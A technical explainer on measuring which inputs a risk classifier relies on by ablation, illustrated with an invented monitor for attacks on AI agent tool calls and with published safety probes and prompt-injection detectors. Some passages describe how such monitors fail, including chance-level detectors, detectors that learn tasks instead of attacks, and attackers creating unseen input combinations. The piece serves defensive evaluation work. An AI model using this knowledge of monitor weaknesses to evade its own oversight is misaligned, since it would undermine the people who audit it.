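# Removing inputs from a risk classifier: how to test what it relies on, and what it means when accuracy rises

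## What removing an input from a risk classifier can show

A risk classifier is a model that uses a set of measurements to detect a danger, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack or an attacker tampering with an AI agent's session. People who build and audit these models usually find out which measurements matter by ablation, which means removing one and measuring the change in performance. Performance normally falls or stays the same, but sometimes it rises. A rise may mean that the measurement was useless, but it can also come from a lucky test set, a shifted alarm level, or an attack pattern that changed between training and testing.

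### A monitor with four inputs

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that calls external tools (file search, e-mail, a database) and wants to catch sessions in which someone has altered the calls or the replies. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes detectors that do this using tool names, arguments and responses. The monitor below is a much smaller, invented example. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

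| Input | What it records | Weight | Value in one session | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound call | 1 if the agent used a tool that sends data out, otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Response length | Thousands of characters returned by tools | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Argument hash | A number from 0 to 1 computed from the exact text of the arguments | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Content score | Resemblance of the text to known attacks, from 0 to 1 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |

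The constant is −4, so the total for this session is 1.0 and the score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

An input, or feature, is one measured quantity that the classifier uses. The label is the correct answer for a session, here "attacked" or "benign". Developers fit the weights on training data, which consists of sessions with known labels, and then measure performance on test data, which consists of labelled sessions not used for fitting. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The session above would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

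Now take 200 test sessions, 20 of them attacked, and run the same monitor at both thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked sessions flagged | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Benign sessions flagged | 8 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Accuracy is the share of all sessions that the monitor classifies correctly. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine (16 of 24 at the lower threshold), and recall is the share of attacked sessions that set off an alarm (16 of 20). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked session scores above a random benign one. There are 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs here,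 and the attacked session scores higher in 3,312 of them, or 92%.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, without changing the model, increased accuracy by one point and let five more attacks through. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.90, because 90% of the sessions are benign. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reports an extreme real case from a replay of 200 sessions of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Attackers had targeted 160 of the sessions. Two of the monitors had an AUC of exactly 0.500, no better than chance, yet their accuracy was 0.800 at a threshold of zero, where they flagged everything, and 0.200 at a threshold of 0.5, where they flagged nothing.

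How the data is split into training and test sets can matter more than the choice of score. Zavrak trained a detector on metadata alone (tool names, argument hashes and response lengths). Its AUC was 0.898 when a random split put sessions from the same tasks in both sets, but 0.640 when all the test tasks were new to it. Different tasks call for different tools, so a detector can appear to recognise attacks when it has learned to recognise tasks.

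### Classifiers of this size in real use

Models hardly more complicated than the four-input monitor guard some of the most capable AI systems of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage defence against harmful cyber use. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal computations (its activations) as input, screens all traffic. Whatever the probe flags as cyber-related goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. For an earlier system with the same design, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries over one month of deployment.

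*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear probe that takes a weighted sum of activations, adds a constant and applies the same squeezing function as the monitor above. It then adds smoothing across neighbouring words. Google DeepMind has put probes into the user-facing versions of Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic type as a small logistic regression or neural network with a threshold on its score.

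Classifiers differ in how many inputs they have. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fit a plain logistic regression to the activations at just one layer and one word-position of a model with seven billion parameters, and even that probe has 3,584 weights, one for each input. None of those inputs has a name like "response length", so an evaluator is more likely to remove a whole layer than a single number. The same reasoning about removal applies to a group of inputs.

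Developers also set thresholds for different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues tuned some of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms on a separate validation set, weighting false alarms most heavily. Any single score shows only part of the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. For example, Fable 5.1's safeguards reach the ceiling of Anthropic's test of recall on harmful cyber requests, but they also block more legitimate defensive coding than Claude Opus 5's safeguards do.

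### Where the word comes from

Ablation is a term from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Allen Newell is usually credited with bringing it into AI, in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems that was printed in 1975. Newell's problem was that engineers design the parts of such a system one by one but can't tell from the design how much each part contributes to the whole. They can measure a part's contribution by removing it and running the system again.

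The method assumes graceful degradation, meaning that the system still works, though less well, with the part missing. A car will not move without its fuel pump or without its gearbox, so removing each in turn cannot show which matters more.

A logistic regression with one term deleted still returns a score, so a classifier seems to satisfy the assumption, but that score may be badly off. Deleting the content term from the monitor lowers the example session's score from 0.73 to 0.12, partly because the monitor has lost evidence and partly because the constant of −4 was set for all four terms. The evaluator therefore has to choose between retraining the classifier without the input (refit removal) and keeping the trained model but overwriting the input with uninformative values (fixed-model removal).

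### Three questions in one

That choice depends on what "which inputs matter" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different questions.

One question is whether this trained model uses the input, which fixed-model removal tests. The answer depends on the model's weights. The argument hash has a weight of 0.2, and changing it from 0 to 1 raises the example session's score from 0.71 to 0.75, so the monitor uses the hash a little, whether or not it should.

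Another question is whether the input carries information about the label. The answer depends only on the sessions, whether or not anyone has trained a classifier. The hash probably carries almost no information, because two nearly identical commands get unrelated numbers. It can help only when exactly the same text appears again.

For most inputs, though, the effect of removal depends on which other inputs the classifier has. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2004) gives an example using yes/no signs of disease. With no signs, the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time. One sign cuts the error to 22%, another used alone cuts it to 24%, and both together cut it to 12.3%. The weaker sign therefore reduces the error by 6 percentage points on its own, but by 9.7 when added to the stronger one.

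Kuncheva and colleagues also give a case where one sign, used alone, changes no decision for a group of patients and helps only after a second sign has divided the group. Their figures imply that errors in that group make up 10% of all cases when neither sign is used, and still 10% when only the first is used. Using only the second lowers this to 9%, and using both lowers it to 5.6%. The first sign is informative on its own, but it doesn't shift the probabilities enough to change a decision. They conclude that nobody can estimate a feature's contribution in isolation, even in this very simple setting.

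Refit removal tests whether a model does better when retrained with the input than without it. The result depends on the combination of learning method, training data and other inputs.

The three answers can easily differ. If the monitor had a fifth input, the number of words in the tool responses, training might give it a weight near zero because it carries almost the same information as the number of characters. The model would then hardly use the word count, even though it is informative by itself, and a retrained model would do about equally well with or without it. The model does use the hash, which carries almost no information, and retraining without it may help slightly.

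In a published comparison, Zavrak replaced metadata with content (numerical summaries of the text of arguments and responses) and retrained the classifier. The AUC on new tasks rose from 0.640 to 0.891. This is good evidence that content carries a great deal of predictive information that metadata lacks. It does not show whether metadata would still add something to content, because the swap removed one and added the other at the same time.

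### Why an ideal classifier loses nothing from an extra input

If a classifier always output the true probability that a session with a given combination of input values is attacked, giving it another input could never make it worse.

Take all the sessions that look identical on the inputs it already has. Let a be the share of all sessions that fall in this group and are attacked, and b the share that fall in it and are benign. The ideal classifier gives the whole group the commoner label, so its error there is the smaller of the two, min(a, b). A new yes/no input splits the group in two, with a = a₁ + a₀ and b = b₁ + b₀. The error becomes

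min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₀, b₀).

The first term is at most a₁ and the second at most a₀, so their sum is at most a. By the same reasoning, the sum is at most b, so it cannot exceed min(a, b), the error before the split. The same argument applies to every group and to inputs with more than two values, which split each group into more pieces.

For example, labelling a group of 30 attacked and 70 benign sessions as benign produces 30 errors. If the new input divides the group into 25 attacked with 20 benign and 5 attacked with 50 benign, labelling each part by its majority reduces the errors to 20 + 5 = 25. If it divides the group into two halves with the same mix, the errors stay at 30. Kuncheva and colleagues prove the result for independent yes/no features, though the version here does not require independence. They remark that the field treats the result as a postulate and seldom writes out the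 proof.

Adding an input cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, AUC or F1, because a classifier can ignore the input and use any rule it could use before. But a classifier built to minimise errors can still do worse on other measures after gaining an input. Suppose it flags every session in a group of 51 attacked and 49 benign sessions. A new input then identifies 11 of the attacked sessions with certainty, leaving 40 attacked and 49 benign sessions that the classifier can't tell apart. It now makes the fewest errors by flagging only the 11. Its errors fall from 49 to 40, but the number of attacks it catches falls from 51 to 11.

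So if removing an input raises accuracy, and the gain would persist on a much larger test set, at least one assumption of the ideal case must be false.

The most likely failure is that the learner does not know the true probabilities and has to estimate them from a limited number of examples. Kuncheva and colleagues describe the resulting pattern, called the peaking phenomenon or the Hughes paradox, in which error falls as inputs are added, reaches a minimum and then rises. Wu and Wei trained two probes on the same seven-billion-parameter model, one that reads every layer and has 100,352 weights, and one that reads a single layer and has 3,584. The larger probe needs more labels to approach its best performance and overtakes the smaller one only when labels are plentiful. This is what we would expect if the difficulty lies in estimation, although the comparison is not a clean ablation because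 the larger probe also combines words differently.

The proof also assumes that the probabilities the classifier uses match those in the sessions it will classify. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, and the probes could not have learned what long prompts look like from any amount of extra short-prompt data. If an input's relation to the label changes between training and use, the input can make the classifier less accurate, and removing it can help.

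Finally, the proof assumes that both classifiers are evaluated on the same sessions, with the same labels and the same score. Real comparisons can violate this assumption without anyone noticing. If the evaluator had left out sessions with no recorded argument hash, removing the hash as an input brings those sessions back into the test set, so the two versions are no longer tested on the same sessions. Or the refitted monitor's scores may run a little lower, so that a threshold of 0.5 now acts as a stricter one did before. In the 200-session example, a stricter threshold by itself raised accuracy by one point but caused five missed attacks.

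## Choosing how to take the input out

Deleting the content term from the four-input monitor is one way to remove an input, but other ways can give opposite results on the same model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines 26 methods for explaining models and finds that each combines three choices: how to remove the input, what to measure afterwards, and how to summarise each input's effect.

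Deleting the content term involved three choices, which were to replace the input with zero, measure a single score, and remove one input while keeping the others. An evaluator who wants to know whether the monitor would catch more attacks without content has to measure errors over a whole test set instead. An evaluator who suspects that two inputs overlap has to try removing several combinations. The three choices are largely independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by combining them in different ways.

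Evaluators usually measure an input's importance as the model's loss after the input is removed minus its loss before. Loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, averaged over the test cases. The simplest loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong. If removing an input lowers the loss, its importance is negative.

### Training again without the input

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, a form of refit removal that works with any model. (A covariate is an input.) For input j it is the loss of the version trained without j minus the loss of the version trained with it, both on test cases:

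LOCO(j) = mean L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)) − mean L(Y, f(X))

Here Y is the label, X is the full set of inputs, X₋ⱼ is those inputs without input j, f and f₋ⱼ are the models trained on X and X₋ⱼ, respectively, and L is the loss on one case.

Testing every input takes one training run per input plus one for the full model. That is only five runs for the monitor, but 3,585 for a probe with 3,584 inputs. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software package of that name, recommends several refits per input when training involves randomness, which multiplies the number of runs.

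LOCO is never negative for an ideal classifier, so a negative value reflects the learner, the sample or the test conditions.

### Overwriting the input with a constant

It is cheaper to keep the trained model and give it the same value c for input j in every case:

importance(j) = mean L(Y, f(c, X₋ⱼ)) − mean L(Y, f(X))

The evaluator doesn't have to retrain the classifier, only run it once more on the test data. The usual choices for c are zero and the input's average in the training data. If the content score averages 0.2, overwriting it with that average gives the example session a score of 0.23, while overwriting it with zero gives 0.12.

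In a logistic regression, changing the constant that replaces an input shifts every session's total by the same amount. The sessions stay in the same order, so AUC is the same for every constant. But the number of alarms at a fixed threshold changes, so overwriting with zero can raise accuracy merely by having the same effect as a stricter threshold. In a decision tree, the constant sends every session that reaches a split on that input down the same branch, so even AUC can depend on which constant is used.

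The average can also be a value that no real case has. If 30% of sessions make an outbound call, the average of that input is 0.3, but its value for any one session is either 0 or 1.

### Shuffling the input across cases

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced shuffling in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The evaluator puts the values of input j in random order, so that each session receives some other session's value, and runs the unchanged model. As Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, set it out, importance is the resulting increase in loss. Using an average where Breiman used a sum,

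importance(j) = mean L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)) − mean L(Y, f(X)),

where X̃ⱼ is the shuffled input. Shuffling preserves how often each value occurs but breaks the input's connection with the label. It needs only predictions, though evaluators should average over several random orders.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this into a measure called model reliance, the loss with switched values divided by the original loss. A reliance of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss, and 1 means that the loss stays the same. They combine each case's value of the input with the label and other inputs of every other case, rather than shuffling the values once at random. With n cases, this takes n(n − 1) predictions, or 39,800 for 200 sessions. They also give a version that splits the cases into two halves and swaps values between them, which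 takes only 200 predictions for the same sessions.

Reliance can fall below 1, which means the model predicts better when the input is scrambled. This can happen, for example, when a model treats an input and the outcome as positively correlated but the correlation is negative.

### Shuffling only what the other inputs cannot predict

Plain shuffling also breaks the input's connections with the other inputs, which conditional shuffling preserves. Conditional shuffling uses the same formula but draws X̃ⱼ from the input's distribution among cases with the same values of the other inputs.

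Few cases match exactly, so the evaluator has to estimate that distribution. One method predicts input j from the others, subtracts the predictions from the actual values, shuffles these differences across cases, and adds them back to the predictions. If the monitor recorded the word and character counts of each tool response, a 500-word response would receive a different character count that is still plausible for 500 words. The main drawback is that each input needs an extra model, which predicts the input rather than the label.

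This approximation can still produce points outside the range of the data. Some of the new points did fall outside it when Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, tried the method on two inputs that ranged from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of 0.95. To fix this, they convert each input to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the differences on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new data then follow the original distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal.

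### Removing a group, or keeping only one input

An evaluator can refit without a whole set S of inputs, such as all the metadata:

importance(S) = mean L(Y, f₋ₛ(X₋ₛ)) − mean L(Y, f(X))

Each group requires one training run, but n inputs form 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one. Four inputs give 16 groups, and twenty give more than a million. Evaluators therefore usually choose a few sensible groups in advance.

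At the other extreme, leave-one-covariate-in trains a model on input j alone and compares it with the best constant prediction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for finding out whether an input has any association with the label when nothing else is known. Burk and colleagues think it is rarely useful in practice, because simpler statistics measure the association between two variables.

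Both methods can miss things. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and a label that is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. A model trained on either coin alone does no better than guessing, at 50% accuracy, but a model trained on both is always right. Removing either coin from that model and refitting lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, combine these comparisons by averaging the improvement from adding an input over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. In the coin example, a coin contributes nothing when added first and 50 points when added second, so each coin's Shapley value is 25 points.

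### Two identical inputs

Suppose inputs A and B are always equal, and their shared value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of that value, and the model outputs the sign of A + B.

| What the evaluator does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Shuffles A | 75% |
| Shuffles A conditional on B | 100% |
| Overwrites A with its mean, 0 | 100% |
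| Overwrites A with 1 | 66% |
| Refits without A | 100% |
| Refits without A and B | 50% |
| Trains on A alone | 100% |

After plain shuffling, A is an unrelated draw from the same distribution. Half the time it has the same sign as B, and the sum is right. Otherwise the signs differ and the sum takes the sign of the number with the larger magnitude, which is B in half of those cases. The accuracy is therefore 50% + 25% = 75%. Conditional shuffling changes nothing, because B determines the value of A.

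If the evaluator overwrites A with its mean, 0, the model outputs the sign of B, which is correct. This result depends on the mean lying exactly on the boundary between the two labels. If the evaluator overwrites A with 1 instead, the model outputs the sign of B + 1, which is wrong whenever B lies between −1 and 0. This happens 34% of the time.

Refitting without just one of A and B doesn't lower accuracy, because the new model can use the other input. These results don't justify removing both, because a model with neither input would do no better than chance, which is 50% here because the label is positive half the time.

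Shapley values give the copies A and B 25 points each, since whichever is added first contributes 50 and the other contributes nothing. The two coins got the same values, although removing one coin makes the model useless and removing one copy does no harm. So an evaluator can't use Shapley values alone to decide which inputs are safe to drop.

Plain shuffling is a poor way to look for gains, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose B and the label stay the same, A is now noise unrelated to either, and a badly trained model still outputs the sign of A + B. Its accuracy is 75%. Shuffling A replaces noise with noise, so accuracy stays at 75% and A seems harmless. Refitting the model without A, or replacing A with its mean, raises accuracy to 100%, a gain that shuffling misses.

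### The dispute over shuffling

In the two-copies example, shuffling can give the model a session with A = 1.5 and B = −0.8, although the two are always equal in real data. Training does not determine how a model should classify such a session. Classifiers that use the sign of A, A + B or 2A − B are all perfectly accurate on real data, but shuffling A lowers their accuracy to 50%, 75% and 35% (worse than chance) respectively.

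Hooker and Mentch argue that plain shuffling is misleading whenever inputs depend on each other and the model is flexible, because it tests the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. In a model that includes gender and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Shuffling an irrelevant input can make it look important if it is correlated with a relevant one. In one example, a random forest is trained on 200 cases with two inputs that have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depends only on the first input, apart from a little noise. Where there are data, the forest's predictions vary almost entirely with that input. A case with a high value of one input and a low value of the other lies far from all the training cases. Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that land in the same branch, and for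 such a case these may come from either end of the data. Shuffling the second input moves cases into this empty region, so the forest's predictions change.

Shuffling an input can also mislead when the model is linear. Ewald and colleagues simulated data in which two inputs were nearly identical and neither was related to the outcome. A linear regression with interaction terms gave them weights of 0.36 and −0.36, so their contributions nearly cancelled on the unshuffled data. Shuffling either input broke the cancellation, which made both appear to matter.

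On real data the errors can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues used a standard dataset of 506 records of house values, which have a variance of about 84. In a regression with interactions, plain shuffling gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220, while their conditional method gave it 0.72. If the 220 is in squared error, as their theory uses, the model with that variable shuffled was far worse than one that predicted the average value for every house.

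Keeping the model fixed lets us measure how much that particular model relies on an input. Fisher and colleagues point out that LOCO depends on two models, so it doesn't measure this for either one. An auditor of a deployed monitor wants to know what that monitor relies on, and may be unable to retrain it. In the two-copies example, refitting shows that a monitor could do without A, but not that the present monitor would drop to 75% if a logging fault attached A's values to the wrong sessions. Fisher and colleagues say that measuring a model's reliance on its inputs can help find scenarios in which the model may fail.

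Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, so "All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" proposes reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. If even the highest is low, developers can drop the input with little loss of accuracy, whichever of these models they train. If even the lowest is high, all of these models rely heavily on the input. The paper applies this range to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and concludes that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not its dominant factors.

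Borgonovo and colleagues call unrestricted shuffling flawed. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, is also an author of the earlier model-reliance paper. They still keep the model fixed and only restrict the shuffling. Covert and colleagues also favour the conditional approach, arguing that no other way of averaging out an input is consistent with the standard rules of probability.

Conditional shuffling does not fully answer the auditor's question either, because it measures whether the model uses information that no other input supplies. In the two-copies example, it gives A an importance of zero even though the model gives A half the weight. For an audit, plain shuffling seems defensible if the auditor describes the result as the effect of scrambled values and checks whether the shuffled cases could occur. A monitor's behavior on strange cases can matter because attackers may create combinations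 that are absent from the training data. Plain shuffling is still weak evidence about whether the next version should include the input.

### What simulations find

In a simulation, researchers choose how the outcome arises, so they can compare an importance measure with the true importance of each input. But they also have to decide what counts as true importance, and that choice can reverse their conclusion about the measure.

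Hooker and Mentch used the same ten-input equation as Borgonovo and colleagues. Inputs 1 to 5 each have a coefficient of 1, and inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch treat the coefficients as the true measure of importance, so inputs 1 to 5 should tie. By that standard, plain shuffling ranked the inputs correctly for linear models, but for random forests and neural networks it ranked inputs 1 and 2 above inputs 3 to 5.

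Borgonovo and colleagues define each input's true importance as what it adds to the other inputs, which is 0.033 for each member of the correlated pair and 0.176 for each of inputs 3 to 5. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network on 2,000 cases and repeated the experiment 50 times. Plain shuffling overstated the pair's importance even for the linear model, where its estimates stayed close to 0.167, the correct value without correlation. Their conditional method nearly matched the true values for the linear model and the neural network, but was less consistent for the forest.

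Burk and colleagues give a smaller example, using random forests on one dataset of 5,000 cases. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. Input x₂ has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Plain shuffling gave x₁ a score of 6.67 and x₂ a score of 0.152 (2.3% of x₁'s score). One form of conditional replacement gave 3.06 and 0.0036 (0.1%), and refitting gave 0.753 and 0.0023 (0.3%). All three methods scored x₁ far above x₂, but plain shuffling overstated x₂'s importance the most.

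Refitting also gave x₄ a score of 0.004, slightly higher than x₂'s. This may be because the forest software by default considers two inputs at each split when it has four, but only one when it has three. Removing any input would then change this setting as well as the data the forest learns from.

In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) ran a larger study of 48 scenarios with 50 repetitions each. They varied the number of training cases (200 or 1,000), the number of inputs (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs of inputs (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the form of the relation to the outcome. Some inputs affected the outcome, some were noise, and some were proxies, which had no effect themselves but could be correlated with an input that did. For each measure, they selected as many of the top-scoring inputs as there were inputs with an effect,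 then used F1 to compare the selection with the correct set.

Refit removal did well when the relation was linear or had a threshold, with an average F1 of about 0.94 to 0.99 for boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees) and tabular foundation models (neural networks pretrained to make predictions from tables). When the inputs mattered only through products of pairs, F1 fell to between 0.79 and 0.83 for these models and was only 0.365 for a regularised linear regression. The linear regression cannot represent a product, so removing one of the inputs involved has little effect on it.

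In the scenarios with products, no input predicts anything alone, so the correct score for every single-input model is zero. For boosted trees, the absolute scores of all the inputs summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance, on average. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen had reused settings tuned for the full set of inputs, and suggest that this may have made the single-input models overfit. Some of these models could then do worse than a constant guess, and their inputs would get negative importance because of the tuning.

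Their study did not test shuffling and used Shapley values only with ten inputs, so it does not rank all the removal methods. Its models also predict a number rather than a risk label, as do those in the ten-input simulations and the example from Burk and colleagues. The results are good evidence about how correlation and the choice of learner distort measured importance, but the errors may be larger or smaller for a risk classifier.

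### Matching the method to the question

How to remove an input depends on the question being asked. An evaluator deciding whether to include an input in the next version of a classifier should normally refit the classifier without it, because that is what the developers would do if they dropped it.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Method | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a retrained classifier do better without this input? | Refit removal | One training run per input | Copies of the same information each look worthless |
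| Can a whole set of inputs go? | Refitting without the group | One training run per group | Someone has to choose the groups |
| How badly would the deployed model do if this input's values were scrambled? | Plain shuffling | Predictions only | Tests combinations that may never occur, and misses harm from pure noise |
| Does the deployed model use information that only this input supplies? | Conditional shuffling | One model per input to predict its values | Gives zero to exact copies even if the model uses them |
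| What does the deployed model do when this input is neutral? | Overwriting with the mean | Predictions only | Depends on the constant and can shift scores past the threshold |
| Does this input predict the label by itself? | Training on one input | One small training run per input | Misses inputs that work only in combination |
| How should several inputs share the credit? | Shapley values | Up to every combination of inputs | Can't tell copies from inputs that need each other |

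## Running the comparison and choosing the score

Refit removal compares two training runs, which must differ only in the removed input for the comparison to be fair. This takes some care because removing an input can also change how developers should prepare the remaining data, how strongly they should regularize the model, and how many sessions score above the threshold.

To test the argument hash in the four-input monitor, an evaluator would take these steps in order:

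1. Write down what counts as an attacked session and which sessions to test on, and use the same definition and list for both versions.
2. Split the sessions into a training set, a validation set (for choosing settings) and a test set, keeping all sessions from one task or scenario together.
3. Redo every preparation step that learns from data, such as scaling or filling in missing values, on the training set alone. Do this once with the hash and once without it.
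4. Tune regularisation separately for each version, trying the same candidate values on the same validation sessions. Regularisation is a penalty on complexity, such as large weights, that discourages a model from fitting accidents in the training data.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and give both versions the same seeds.
6. Set each version's threshold on the validation sessions by one rule, such as "1% of benign sessions raise an alarm", and then leave it alone.
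7. Run both versions once on the test set, which nobody has used until then.

### What goes wrong when a step is missing

Changing the definition of an attack can affect a score as much as adding or removing an input. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a narrow definition, which counts only sessions where the attack visibly took effect, with a wider one that also counts sessions where the agent used the tampered material without the expected effect. Across 21 combinations of detector and data source, switching to the wider definition changed AUC by between −0.045 and +0.010.

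Changing the test cases causes the same problem. In *CredWise* (2026), a paper on credit risk, adding three loan features, including the interest rate, raises AUC from 0.6985 to 0.7198 on a random split of the data. The paper tests its final model on loans from a later year, where the AUC is 0.7109. Comparing that figure with the 0.6985 of the model without those features would put the gain at 0.012 instead of 0.021. The paper warns against comparing results across the two setups.

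Splitting related sessions between training and test sets lets a classifier score well by memorising. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, trained a random forest on 2,520 agent sessions and got an AUC of 0.99 with random splits, but 0.907 when related sessions were kept in the same set. The sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of input values. A lookup table that memorised these combinations did as well as the forest. When the test set contained only new combinations, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the more common label.

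In an ablation, a random split therefore overstates the value of any input that helps the model recognise a scenario, such as the argument hash. Removing the hash might lower the score under a random split but leave it unchanged, or even raise it, under a grouped one.

How to group the cases depends on where the classifier will be used. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, recommends keeping all samples from one patient on the same side of the split. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) allows an exception when the claim is about data whose cases depend on each other in the same way. A company whose agent repeats the same fifty tasks every day could reasonably test on those tasks. But if the claim is about future sessions, the test set should contain nothing older than the training set.

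Preparing the data before splitting it lets information from the test set into training, though the damage is often small. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) points out that training and test data usually have similar distributions, so scaling them together barely changes the model. Selecting inputs by their match with the labels before the split is much more dangerous. Suppose a developer has 20 sessions and 1,000 random yes/no inputs. On average, 1.3 of those inputs will match at least 17 of the 20 labels by luck. If the developer picks one of them and then splits the sessions into two halves, that input will be right about 85% of the time in each half but 50% of the time on new sessions. *bioLeak* (2026) describes the same error in genomics, where choosing genes before splitting the data can substantially inflate results even for a simple classifier.

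The developer also has to rerun input selection for the smaller version. If they keep the ten best inputs and one of them is the hash, deleting it leaves nine, whereas a new selection would add a replacement.

Without retuning, removing an input can produce a gain that has little to do with that input. If the penalty on large weights is too small for the full version, removing almost any weak input makes the model simpler and may improve it, but tuning the full version properly might have done the same. Retuning only the smaller version is just as bad, because it gives that version an extra chance to improve.

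Using the same seeds for both versions makes small differences easier to see. Suppose three seeds give the full version F1 scores of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, and the smaller version 0.71, 0.75 and 0.79. The smaller version scores 0.01 higher each time, a difference that unmatched seeds could easily have hidden. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses this design to compare three sets of inputs over 10 paired runs. The pairing is never perfect, because a learner that selects inputs at random will make different selections from 41 inputs than from 42, even with the same seed. The number of runs and sessions an evaluator needs depends on sampling error.

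An evaluator who removes each of 42 inputs in turn and keeps the version with the best test score has used the test set to choose a model. Part of that version's lead is probably luck. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) advises researchers to set a test set aside at the start and use it once, to measure a single final model. An ablation has to measure two models, but the evaluator should choose both before using the test set.

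### Why the scores disagree

Removing an input can change how a classifier ranks sessions, how many sessions pass the threshold, or both. A change in ranking can affect every evaluation score, but a change in the number that pass affects only F1 and accuracy.

Two classifiers with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose classifier A scores half of all attacked sessions above every benign one and scores the other half no differently from benign sessions. Its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Classifier B scores every attacked session above 75% of the benign ones and below the remaining 25%, so its AUC is also 0.75. If the company can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign sessions, A catches about half of the attacks and B catches none. At a false-alarm rate of 25%, B catches all of them and A catches 62.5%.

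This happens with real detectors too. *PromptShield* (2025) compares its own detector of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a language model reads) with earlier ones. Among the earlier detectors, PromptGuard had the highest AUC, 0.874, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at low false-alarm rates. At a false-alarm rate of 1% of benign cases, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks.

F1 has a different weakness. It can be written as

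F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (alarms + attacks).

Flagging one more session, with probability p of being an attack, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises whenever p is greater than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. A useless classifier that gives every session the same score gets its best F1 by flagging every session. When half the sessions are attacks, that F1 is 0.67.

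A version can therefore gain F1 just by raising more alarms. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts and tested it on whole datasets held out of training. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848 with no change to the model. On one of the datasets, keeping the threshold at 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points.

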